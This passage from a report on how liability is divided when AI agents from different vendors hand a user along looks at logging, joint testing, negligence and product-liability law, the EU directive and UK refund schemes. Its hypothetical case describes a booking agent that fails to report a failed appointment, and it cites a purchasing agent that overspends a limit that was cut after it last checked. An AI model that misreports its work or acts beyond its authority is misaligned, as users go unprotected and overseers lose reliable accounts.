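The first three entries show that A had the crucial fact and left it out. B never asked about medicines, though it did not ignore a warning. C tried to book but did not report that it had no answer, and B's staff missed the alert. The last entry and the case against C would be very different if C had sent B a confirmation that B never passed on.

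The first entry proves that the sentence was in the conversation, but not that A's model identified it as important. Experts and tests are needed to determine whether it should have.

The last entry is the easiest to overlook when designing a log. Software normally logs events, and a booking that never arrives produces none, so B's system has to write an entry when the deadline passes. Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record at every handoff showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. These records would cover most of the table but not the missed deadline, because no handoff took place on Friday morning.

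### The risks of keeping such logs

These logs would hold some of the most intimate things people tell a chatbot. The first entry shows that the woman was taking an antidepressant, and HL7 cautions that recorded prompts may need protection because they can contain such details.

Joining the records also creates a privacy risk. Flanagan worries that identifiers meant to establish trust in an agent could also let services connect everything it does for one person. An agent's instructions can reveal far more than a browsing history. Flanagan's example is a request for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without her employer finding out.

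The three vendors could reduce both risks by keeping the message text out of the common log. The log needs only the handoff number, the time, the company, the status and the fingerprint of each message. The text would stay with the companies that already have it, and an investigator could check it against the fingerprints later. Each chain of handoffs should get a new random number so that nobody can use the numbers to follow a user for years. The companies should mix a secret random value into each fingerprint. Otherwise someone could guess a short message such as "User has trouble sleeping", compute its fingerprint and see whether it matched.

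Deciding how long to keep the text is harder. Quick deletion protects users, but harm may become apparent only weeks later, and a lawsuit may take years. A reasonable compromise might be to offer the user a copy and then delete the text after a few months unless someone reports harm. The fingerprints could then confirm that her copy was genuine.

Companies also have a reason to keep poor records. A's first two entries would be the best evidence against it, so its lawyers might prefer that they didn't exist. B would want a log proving that it never received the missing fact. If logging is voluntary, companies will probably log less the more they have to hide. A common minimum standard would remove the advantage of keeping poor records, and the owner of an app store or marketplace could impose one without waiting for a law. How much a missing log hurts a company in court depends on who bears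 the burden of proof.

### Joint testing before release

A company can test its own agent thoroughly and still miss a failure that occurs only when the agent works with someone else's. Reid and colleagues call this a joint evaluation gap. Their main solution is mandatory joint testing, in which organisations run their agents together in a closed, realistic environment and share the results.

For the worked case, the vendors could extend the earlier test of the handoff message to all three systems. They could invent a user who needs an appointment at a clinic that never answers, then check whether B notices and a person calls her. Someone who had seen none of the tests could then try to work out from the logs alone where each failure began. If that person could not, the vendors would learn, before anyone was hurt, that their logs were not enough to trace a failure to its source.

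The vendors would have to repeat these tests after major upgrades, which could become expensive if a general assistant sends users to hundreds of services. It would make sense to start with the services where a missing fact could cause serious harm.

A cannot do joint testing if it does not know in advance where it will send people. Reid and colleagues suggest that such a company build plausible counterparties, perhaps using copies of its own agent, and test against those. They consider this less reliable than joint testing because the results depend on the company's assumptions. For example, A might build a simulated sleep coach that always asks about medicines and conclude that its summaries were safe. Several groups are developing shared test environments, but hosting agents from independent companies over long periods is still an open research problem.

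### Telling the other vendor after an incident

The vendor that caused a problem may not learn of it. The hospital would know about the woman's withdrawal reaction, and she might complain to B, but A could keep sending summaries that omit medicines. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that shared frameworks require participants to report incidents to one another. Without such reports, each company may discover the same failure only when it causes harm in its own system.

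Existing duties to report improper hospital transfers and data leaks cover only parts of this. Neither would require B to tell A that A's summary had left out a dangerous fact.

A useful notice from B to A could be short, with the handoff number, a description of what went wrong, the software versions involved and whether other users might be at risk. It would not need the woman's name, because A could find her conversation by the number. A would then preserve its records and look for other summaries written by the same version. The HL7 guide describes this kind of use for provenance records, which can help identify the data to recheck if a model or prompt proves faulty.

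B's lawyers might object that a notice could be read as an admission of fault or provoke a claim from A. The vendors could agree that a notice is a report of facts and not an admission of fault, although their agreement would not necessarily bind the woman or a court. They could also limit the duty to notify to serious harm and near misses, because a company that received a notice about every minor problem would soon stop reading them.

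If the vendors share a marketplace, its owner should get a copy of the records. Reid and colleagues argue that some failures become visible only when someone combines data from many participants. For example, one unanswered booking looks like bad luck to B, but the owner might see that C had failed to report back to a dozen other services that month.

Vendors A, B and C share no marketplace and have no agreement with each other, so B would first need to know whom to contact. The handoff message proposed earlier has a field for an address at A that a person monitors.

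## Who is liable under existing law

The woman in the worked case could sue all three vendors together, because courts have long dealt with injuries that several parties helped to cause. She may find it easier to prove that a vendor made a mistake than that the mistake harmed her. She had stopped her antidepressant before she wrote to any of the systems, so she would probably need a medical expert to show that a timely warning or appointment would have prevented or eased the withdrawal reaction.

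Her chances also depend on where she lives. American law leaves most of these questions to the states, the EU is about to apply a new directive on defective products, and the UK still relies on a statute from 1987.

### Negligence and medical referrals

A person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury.

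Vendor A would probably start its defence with a rule American courts apply to doctors. In *Datiz v. Shoob* (1988), New York's highest court said that a doctor who merely refers a patient to another doctor is not liable for the second doctor's negligence. The Illinois Supreme Court took the same view that year in *Reed v. Bascon*. The rule makes sense because the second doctor examines the patient and makes her own decisions, and doctors might refer fewer patients if they had to pay for every specialist's mistakes.

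The referring doctor can still be liable if she employs the other doctor or is his partner, chose him carelessly, or shared control of the treatment. The court in *Datiz* explained that a doctor who takes enough part in decisions about diagnosis or treatment can be jointly liable for them.

In *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* (1981), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held a hospital liable for carelessly selecting a surgeon. The hospital had let him operate there without checking his application, and ordinary checks would have shown that other hospitals had refused or restricted him. He damaged a nerve and an artery while removing a piece of metal from a patient's hip. Because the hospital was admitting a surgeon to its own staff, the case is a closer match for an app store that admits a health service than for a chatbot that suggests one.

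Courts would probably not expect vendor A to investigate every service it mentions. But if A sent thousands of people with health problems to vendor B's sleep coach, A could easily have tried the coach first and noticed that it never asked about medicines.

The referral rule protects a doctor from liability for someone else's mistakes but not her own. An Ohio appeals court held in *Phillips v. Good Samaritan Hospital* (1979) that communicating a diagnosis can matter as much as making it. The woman's best argument against A is also about communication, because she had told A about the antidepressant and A left it out of the summary. A could also have advised her to call her prescriber, whether or not it sent her to B.

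A could reply that a general assistant is not a doctor and had no duty to recognise withdrawal. This is a serious argument, because American courts do not usually require people to rescue strangers. In most states, however, someone who takes on a task to protect another person is liable for doing it carelessly if the carelessness increased the danger or the other person relied on the task being done. The woman may well have relied on the summary, because she had just explained her problem to A and had little reason to explain it again to B.

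A might also argue that B's failure to ask about medicines, rather than the summary, caused the harm. Courts generally do not excuse the first careless party if the later carelessness was foreseeable, and A could easily foresee that a sleep coach would rely on the summary it receives.

The duty of care is clearest for B, which had accepted her. B's coach never asked about medicines, and in the version of the case with full logs, B's staff did not open the alert about the missing booking. The claim against C is weaker because C may have owed its duty only to B, and she would have to show that she could have seen a doctor in time if C had reported the problem. If the clinic had no free appointments that week, she would need to argue that B's staff would have called her and found her other help.

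All three vendors would point out that she stopped the medicine herself and never mentioned it to B. Most American states would reduce her compensation by her share of the fault, and many would deny it if she were mostly to blame. She would answer that people often stop medicines without advice, and that she did tell the first system she spoke to.

### Whether vendor A made a referral or provided a service

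The referral rule helps A only if a court sees B as a separate provider. If B looked like part of A's service, the woman could rely on apparent agency, which makes a company liable for the acts of someone it presents as acting on its behalf.

Many hospital emergency doctors work for outside firms, but patients rarely know this. In *Gilbert v. Sycamore Municipal Hospital* (1993), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a hospital can be liable for such a doctor's negligence if it presents itself as the provider of emergency care, the patient does not know that the doctor is independent, and the patient relies on the hospital for care.

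Liability therefore depends a great deal on what the user sees. Telling her to go to another company's service is close to a referral. When the first vendor's system calls the second behind the scenes, she has no reason to think another company is involved. A transfer inside one app falls between these cases. A clear message that she is about to talk to another company would help the first vendor's defense, while a continuous conversation under one logo would help her claim against it.

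If B pays A a commission, A would look less like a neutral adviser, and a court might expect it to take more care in choosing B. The commission would not by itself make the companies partners.

In the worked case, A's handoff to B was probably a referral, whereas B only delegated a booking to C. B would not automatically be liable for C's carelessness, since companies are generally not liable for what their independent contractors do. The user's stronger claim against B is that B itself made a mistake by failing to check on the booking.

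### Product liability and the Garcia ruling

Product liability focuses on a product's defects rather than the maker's conduct. The two overlap for design defects, because many American states require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Here she could point to a handoff form with a field for recently stopped medicines as the safer design.

A user suing under product liability law would first have to show that the software is a product. American courts have traditionally refused to treat ideas and information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable. The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. A summary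 that one AI system writes for another to act on seems closer to a chart than to a book.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the most important recent decision on these questions. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked before. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling decided which claims could go forward, not whether anyone was liable.

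In the suit against Google and Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, the judge refused to dismiss the design-defect claim and rejected the argument that software can never be a product, as Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports. The judge also declined, at that stage, to accept that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies, because the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together count as speech. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the judge dismissed only the claim for intentionally causing emotional distress.

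The part about Google matters most when two companies are involved. Under the Florida test that the District Court applied, there are two ways to hold a component's maker liable for harm from the finished product:

- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

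The judge allowed Garcia's claim against Google to proceed because she alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips and cloud services. Showing only that Character.AI used technology similar to a model Google had described publicly would not have been enough. By contrast, in an earlier case, a court found that a company that designed car seats together with the carmaker had not substantially participated in integrating them into the car.

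The judge also allowed a claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it, so carelessness about warning signs is not enough. Garcia supported the claim by citing Google's internal research into the dangers of its own chatbot model and the cloud services it tailored for Character Technologies. A vendor that offers everyone the same standard service would be harder to sue on this basis.

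Google told Law360 that it did not create, design or manage the app or any component of it. Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge was confused by the tragic facts, the novelty of generative AI and uncertainty about the technology. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury or appeal court ruled on the claims against Google in her case.

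The ruling is most relevant to a sleep coach built on another company's model. The model's supplier could be liable if the model itself was defective, or if the supplier helped build it into the coach in an unsafe way. Providing ordinary API access would probably not count as substantial participation, but having engineers spend months adapting the model for B might.

A handoff fits this pattern less well. A's assistant was not a component of B's sleep coach, and the woman used them one after the other. Her simplest argument would be that each was a defective product, A's because its summaries left out medicines and B's because it gave sleep advice without asking about them.

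### Agency law and California's AB 316

An employer is normally liable for what its employees do at work. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool that cannot be an agent in the legal sense. When a company uses an AI system to deal with customers, any liability therefore usually arises from the company's own conduct rather than an agent's.

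In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer because its website chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, puts the principle into statute. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Federal Trade Commission takes a similar approach to consumer protection, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. However, the woman could not sue under the federal law that the agency enforces.

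AB 316 creates no new claim and leaves other defences available. A vendor can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. In the worked case, A could not argue that its model decided by itself to omit the antidepressant, but it could argue that B should have asked.

### Whether the rules assume a single developer

Srinivasan argues that current liability rules assume a single AI system that has an identifiable developer and acts on a person's authority. In her view, that assumption fails when one vendor's agent selects another vendor's agent mid-task. Product liability law assumes that the maker chose the components in advance, and agency law depends on someone having authorised the action. When three companies are involved, AB 316 does not specify which one loses the defence that the AI acted autonomously. The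 rules on several wrongdoers could apply, but she thinks that without records of each handoff, an injured person would find it nearly impossible to prove which agent caused the harm.

The objection to AB 316 seems overstated. The statute covers any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI, so all three vendors could lose the defence at the same time. It leaves open how they would divide the loss, but ordinary law already has rules for that.

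Choosing a partner automatically may also make little difference in a negligence claim, because a court can still assess the company's decision to let its assistant pick outside services. The woman could ask whether A set any minimum requirements for health services, or whether it tested the kinds of summaries its assistant would send. Srinivasan's point is stronger for product liability, where a court would have to decide whether A had assembled a product from parts it never chose.

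Courts have also helped injured people who could not tell which of several defendants was responsible. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction, and a pellet hit a companion in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from, so the California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove he was not responsible. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The same court let him sue the doctors and nurses who had cared for him while he was unconscious, and expected them to explain what had happened.

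These cases offer limited help when evidence is missing. *Summers* requires proof that every defendant was careless, and courts have rarely extended *Ybarra* beyond medical teams. American litigants can also demand each other's documents before trial, which would give the woman access to the vendors' logs if they exist. But she would still face the problem described earlier, that nobody can join the logs.

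If A, B and C each contributed to a single injury, the injured person doesn't need to show that one of them caused all of it. How much she could collect from each depends on the state. Under joint and several liability, she may claim the whole loss from any one liable party, and the party that pays can then bring a recourse claim against the others.

Suppose a court puts her loss at $100,000, made up of $60,000 in hospital bills and lost wages and $40,000 for pain and distress. It finds A 50% at fault, B 30% and C 20%, and C has gone bankrupt.

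| Rule | What A and B can be made to pay |
|---|---|
| Full joint and several liability | $100,000 |
| California: joint for financial losses, separate shares for pain and distress | $92,000 |
| Florida: separate shares for almost all claims | $80,000 |

Good records matter most in states like Florida, where a plaintiff cannot collect the share of damages that a court assigns to a bankrupt or untraceable company.

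Srinivasan's argument is most convincing when nobody made an obvious mistake. If B and C understood "confirmed" differently, as in the earlier example, a court might find that neither company was careless and that each product worked as designed. The rules on several wrongdoers require at least one wrongdoer, so they would not help the user in that case.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

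Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules and deals with several of these problems. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier ones. A sleep coach that B launched in 2025 would stay under the old rules unless B later changed it so much that it counted as a new product.

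An injured person can sue the manufacturer of a defective product without proving carelessness. She can also sue the maker of a defective component if it made the whole product defective and the manufacturer built it in or agreed to its connection. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue its importer or authorised representative, or in some cases the company that handled delivery. Distributors and online marketplaces can be liable in limited circumstances, for instance when she asks a distributor to identify someone in the EU she can sue and it does not do so within a month.

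A digital service that a product needs for one of its functions can be a component. If B's coach relied on C's agent to book appointments, C's agent could count as a component of the coach, making B liable for the combined product and C for its part. That depends on whether B agreed to the connection. If B's system independently found C's agent on the open internet, the parties could dispute whether B had agreed.

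A and B supplied separate products, so each would be liable for defects in its own. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it, including through a connection. A court could therefore ask whether B's coach was safe for users who arrived with another system's incomplete summary, even if it was safe for users who explained their problem fully. It could ask the same question about the misunderstanding over "confirmed", where negligence law might find nobody at fault.

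Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the injured person can claim from a manufacturer, although her own fault can. The company that pays can bring a recourse claim against the others under national law. A manufacturer may agree to waive this claim against a small software firm whose component it uses, but the injured person can still sue the firm.

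The rules on evidence may help her most. She has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Her chat with A and her hospital records might be enough. The order must be proportionate and take account of trade secrets. The court then makes certain assumptions in her favour, which the defendant can try to disprove:

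- **The product was defective** if the defendant does not disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- **The defect caused the damage** if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- **Either or both** if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and she shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

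If A refused to hand over the summary it had sent, a court would presume that the assistant was defective. The outcome is less clear if A had never kept a copy. The presumption for complex cases could also make medical causation easier for her to prove, but she would still need evidence that earlier help would probably have made a difference.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of a flight booked from the wrong city. It also does not treat information by itself as a product, so A and B might argue that a bad summary or bad advice is only information. She would reply that the defect lay in software that regularly removed safety-critical facts. Vendors cannot use their terms of service to exclude liability under the directive.

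The directive works through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. If her country misses the deadline, she cannot invoke the directive directly against a private company, as the EU's Court of Justice established in *Faccini Dori* (1994). National courts would have to interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, so she might spend the first part of her case arguing about which rules apply.

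### Article 25 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also divides duties between companies, but it aims to prevent harm and does not give injured people a claim for compensation. Under Article 25, a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a system the Act classes as high-risk, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and share the necessary information. The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the companies that supply its AI tools, services or components, setting out the information and technical help they will give. Suppliers of many free and open-source tools are exempt.

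These duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

Even then, Article 25 would probably not apply to the worked case. A general assistant and a booking agent are not normally high-risk, and neither is a sleep coach that only offers tips on bedtimes. If B marketed its coach as a treatment for insomnia, the coach could count as a medical device and therefore as high-risk. B would then need a written agreement with the company whose model it used, but not necessarily with A, because Article 25 covers companies that supply parts of a system and A only sent B a user.

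The Act could still help her indirectly. If B broke one of the Act's mandatory safety requirements, a court applying the new product liability rules could presume that the coach was defective.

### The position in the UK

The UK has kept its version of the old European rules in the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is doubtful whether it covers an app that is not sold on a disc or inside a device. The Law Commission published a consultation paper, *Product liability*, in October 2026 as part of a review of this law, and is taking responses until 14 January 2027.

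Until the law changes, the woman would probably rely on negligence. British courts can hold each company that contributed to a single injury liable for the whole of it, and the company that pays can claim a contribution from the others. A vendor's terms cannot exclude liability for injury caused by its negligence.

The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* says that a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if someone else designed or provides the agent. For example, a clinic that offered B's sleep coach to its patients under the clinic's own name could not answer a complaint about misleading claims by blaming B. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate consumers.

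*Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement by the CMA and three other regulators on 30 October, extends this work to agents that act for individual users and explains how existing law applies to them. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers setting out what the regulators expect of firms that bring these agents to market. This guidance is useful to a company that deploys an agent, but it does not settle how A, B and C would share the cost of the woman's injury. Consumer law also concerns how businesses treat their customers, so she would still need to prove negligence to claim for a hospital stay.

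### What the woman would have to prove

The table covers only rules under which she could claim compensation, so it omits AB 316 and Article 25. Under each of these rules, she must also show that earlier help would probably have prevented or reduced the harm, unless a court presumes this in her favour.

| Doctrine | Likely defendant | What she must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A and B; possibly C | The vendor owed her a duty and was careless, for example by omitting the antidepressant, not asking about medicines or not reporting the failed booking |
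| Careless referral (US) | A | A knew, or could easily have found out, that B's coach was unsuitable for her |
| Apparent agency (US) | A, if B's coach looked like part of A's service | A presented the coach as its own, she reasonably believed this and relied on it, and B was careless |
| Product liability (US) | A and B | The software is a product, and its design was defective; in many states, also that a safer design was reasonable |
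| Component liability (US) | The company whose model B's coach uses | The model was defective, or its supplier substantially participated in integrating it in a way that made the coach defective |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A and B; C if its agent was a component of B's coach | The product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, with help from disclosure and presumptions |

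## Proposed rules for dividing liability between vendors

When several people contribute to a harm, it may not be fair to blame any one of them for all of it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the phrase to large systems of AI agents, where they expect the problem to make accountability hard to track. In the worked case, each vendor could say that its mistake would have done little harm if the other two vendors had done their jobs.

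Thompson rejected the common solutions of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the group as a whole. He preferred to judge each official by their own contribution. A liability rule can be more flexible, because it can make a company pay without blaming it for everything. It may make sense to hold a company liable because the user can easily find it, or because it could prevent the next accident most cheaply.

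Dividing liability between vendors requires settling who pays the injured user and who ultimately bears the loss. These can be different companies, since a vendor that pays the user may have a recourse claim against the others. Some of the five rules below settle only one of these questions, so a legislature could combine them.

### Leave it to contracts between vendors

The least intrusive rule lets vendors agree in advance who will bear which losses. Google DeepMind's delegation framework, described earlier, does this through a contract between each pair of agents. The premise is that companies know their products and costs better than a legislature does, so they will assign each risk to whoever can prevent or insure it most cheaply.

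Contracts work best between businesses that can bargain and that stand to lose only money. Reid and colleagues describe a company whose purchasing agent may spend up to $20,000. The company halves the limit during a negotiation, but the agent, which checked its authority only at the start, agrees to a price above the new limit. The terms of a shared marketplace can name an arbitrator, define what counts as evidence and allow time to cancel.

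An injured user has not signed any of these contracts, so she can still sue A even if B has promised to indemnify A (cover A's losses). The promise only determines whether A gets its money back from B.

Some responsibilities are also difficult to hand over by contract. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026), a theory paper from May, distinguishes where a user deals with a service from where responsibility for the result lies. AI agents make it easy to move the user's side of a service to another company. Responsibility moves with it only if the result is easy to check and no professional, regulatory or similar duty ties the responsibility to a particular person or company. A lawyer remains responsible for a brief she files, even if another company's software has correctly verified every citation. A contract might entitle her to compensation from the software company, but it would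 not release her from her duty to the court.

By this reasoning, B could contract out a booking fairly easily, because B can check whether the woman has an appointment. A clinic could not contract out its doctors' responsibility for her treatment in the same way. The theory matters less for a consumer sleep coach, which may have few professional duties. Hydari and Muzaffar support their argument with examples from fields such as auditing and law, but do not test it on data about actual contracts.

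The larger problem in the worked case is that the three vendors have no contracts. Even if they negotiated some, the terms might reflect bargaining power more than ability to prevent harm. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that the company whose agent chooses between outside services controls which services get users, even when everyone uses an open protocol. A could therefore refuse to send users to a small sleep coach unless the coach indemnified it for everything.

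A voluntary industry code could correct some of this. British banks have tried one for "authorised push payment" scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, reports that the code covered around 90% of relevant transactions by 2022. In 2023, its members reimbursed 68% of the money their customers lost to these scams, while other firms reimbursed 17%. (The second figure is 48% if TSB, which ran its own refund guarantee, is included.) Voluntary rules can protect many people, but a customer whose bank hadn't signed up had no claim under the code.

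A promise to pay is also worth little if the company making it has no money. Hydari and Muzaffar expect insurance, certification and warranties to make responsibility easier to transfer, and A could require B and C to carry insurance. A would need to check the policies for exclusions, though. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies since January 2026. A partner could show A a valid insurance certificate and still have no cover for what its chatbot tells people.

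### The vendor the user started with pays first

Under this rule, A would compensate the woman in full and then seek reimbursement from B and C. The premise is that she knows A and should not have to trace a chain of companies she never chose. A is also better placed than she is to demand records from B, particularly if it can stop sending users to B.

Srinivasan suggests a similar rule, under which the developer of the coordinating agent is presumed to bear primary responsibility unless it can prove otherwise. This is one of three options she gives legislators, alongside joint and several liability and shares of fault, and she does not choose between them. The presumption would help the woman less than a duty to pay first, because A could dispute it before paying her anything. It is also unclear which agent coordinated her case. A's assistant sent her to the sleep coach, but B's coach arranged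 the booking, so the presumption might make A primarily responsible for the missing fact and B for the missing appointment.

The EU has applied a pay-first rule to payments for years. When an app starts a payment from a customer's bank account without her authorisation, the European Banking Authority's *Article 73* requires the bank to refund her by the end of the next business day, even if the app caused the problem. If the app's company is liable, it must compensate the bank immediately on request. The company has the burden of proving that it authenticated and recorded the payment properly and that no technical fault affected its part. The bank therefore doesn't have to work out what went wrong inside another company's software.

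This precedent supports charging one company that the customer can easily find and that can afford the refund. In the worked case that company would be A, assuming A is a large vendor. The precedent does not quite support charging the vendor the user started with, because the customer started with the app and the EU made her bank pay. A user might also start with a tiny company's chatbot and end up with a large company's service, and a rule based only on the order of the handoffs would then send her to the company least able to pay. Compulsory insurance would help, as would a right to claim from the next vendor if the original one could not pay.

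The EU's experience also does not show how well the refund rule works on its own. The Council of the EU cites a European Commission evaluation of the payments directive as a whole, which found it largely successful on many of its objectives, despite new types of fraud and continuing barriers for the newer payment services.

A would object that it should not have to pay for other companies' mistakes or bear the risk that they cannot repay it. The usual answer is that A can choose its partners and check their insurance, while the woman can do neither. This answer is good when A picked B from a list of services it had reviewed, but weaker when the woman asked for B by name.

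The EU is extending recourse claims to companies that did not handle the payment. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, an online platform that knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it will be liable to the payment firms that reimbursed the victims. The Council adopted its position on the new rules on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). An AI law could similarly let A recover from the company that supplied the model behind B's coach, if that company had ignored reports of a dangerous fault.

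### Each vendor pays by its share of fault

Of the five rules, making each company pay for its own share of the harm is closest to Thompson's view of blame. Florida already does this for most claims, and it is the second of Srinivasan's options. It appeals to anyone who thinks a company should never pay for someone else's mistake, and it gives each vendor a reason to fix its own mistakes. It works well when the records are complete and every company can pay.

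AI handoffs often leave inadequate records. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares four kinds of automated decision system by whether they can supply six types of evidence about a decision, such as its context, its logic and any human override. Solozobov judges that systems that follow fixed rules can supply five of the six without extra work, while systems of AI agents cannot fully supply any, because decisions, evidence and responsibility are spread across the agents. This is one researcher's analysis of system designs rather than a measurement of real investigations, but it is consistent with the problem of unconnected logs described earlier.

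Even perfect records might not settle how much of the liability each vendor should bear. In another of Solozobov's examples, a model gives a payment a fraud score of 0.72, just under the 0.75 that would trigger a review, and the payment later proves fraudulent. The log shows what happened, but not whether the model or the people who set the threshold were at fault. A's omission and B's failure to ask raise the same difficulty, because either company could have prevented the harm.

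Supporters can reply that courts routinely assign percentages on imperfect evidence. A legislature could also copy the EU payment rule and require each vendor to prove what happened inside its own system. Neither approach helps the woman if one of the companies is bankrupt.

### Each vendor is liable for the whole loss

The EU's product liability directive already imposes joint and several liability, and Srinivasan includes it among her options. The rationale is that if one wrongdoer cannot pay, the others should bear that risk before the injured person does. The rule is best suited to a single injury with several causes and a missing or bankrupt defendant, which closely matches the worked case.

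Large vendors have reason to dislike joint and several liability. A company with 5% of the fault could end up paying all the damages, and it could recover the other vendors' shares only if they were solvent. Lawyers would also look for some small mistake by the richest company in every chain.

Some American states limit joint liability to defendants with more than half of the fault. This protects companies that made minor mistakes, but it works badly when fault is widely spread. In the worked case, A has exactly 50% of the fault, so no vendor would exceed the threshold and the woman would again have to collect a separate share from each one. Adding companies to a chain makes it less likely that any of them has more than half of the fault.

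### A fixed split

A fixed split divides each loss in proportions that the law sets in advance, regardless of what each company did. It suits losses that are frequent, small and similar, where arguing about fault would cost more than it was worth.

The UK has used an equal split for authorised push payment scams since October 2024. The victim's own bank or payment firm must normally reimburse her within five business days, and the firm that received the money must then cover half. The rule therefore combines a fixed split with a duty on one company to pay first. It has limits:

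- Firms need not reimburse more than £85,000 per claim, and may deduct up to £100.
- They may refuse a customer who ignored warnings or was otherwise too careless, unless she was vulnerable in a way that affected her ability to protect herself.
- The rule does not cover international payments, card payments or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

The regulator originally planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

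The reimbursement policy applies even when two firms have no contract with each other. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement consolidated policy statement* (2025) explains that the regulator ordered Pay.UK, which operates the Faster Payments system, to write the policy into its rules, and ordered every firm using the system to comply. Open handoffs between AI systems have no such operator, though an app store could fill that role for the services it admits.

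The equal split seems unfair in any single case, since a careful firm pays as much as a careless one. Over thousands of cases it becomes less unfair, because a firm that prevents more scams has fewer to pay for. Longer chains would create a less obvious problem, because an AI handoff can involve any number of companies, while a payment has only one sender and one receiver. If the law divided losses equally, company A would pay half when it worked only with company B and a third once company C joined, even though A had done nothing differently.

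### What happened after the UK introduced its split

Frontier Economics found that the average monthly value of these scams was 21% lower in the first year of the scheme than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The scheme applied to all firms at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The figures also leave out scams that victims had not yet noticed, as often happens with fake investments.

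Fraud fell most at the firms that started with the most fraud. Frontier Economics reads this as a sign that the scheme worked, since those firms had the most to gain from better controls. This is plausible, but firms with unusually high rates might have improved somewhat anyway.

Its findings on receiving firms are the most relevant to AI handoffs. Before the scheme, these firms generally paid nothing when a criminal used one of their accounts. Once they became liable for half, they had a financial reason to find such accounts and strengthened their checks on incoming payments. Vendor B is in much the same position as a receiving firm before 2024 if it can accept any user Vendor A sends and leave Vendor A to deal with the complaints.

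The share of all losses that firms reimbursed to victims also rose, from 54% to 65%. For scams the rule covers, firms reimbursed 88% of losses (£316 million) over the first 18 months and closed 82% of claims within five business days, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The woman in the worked case, by contrast, could easily wait years for a court judgment.

But reimbursement rates ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because firms record scams differently. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had been careless, while others never used that exception. If the rule had an exception for users who "should have known better" than to stop a medicine, AI vendors would probably apply it just as unevenly.

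The scheme has a small net financial benefit. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly on preventing fraud, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. International scams, which the scheme does not cover, grew by £39 million a year over the period. If the scheme caused all of that growth and scams not yet reported fell as much as reported ones, the net result would range from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics considers this range conservative because fraud would probably have grown without the scheme.

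Evaluators and consultants have also reported several side effects:

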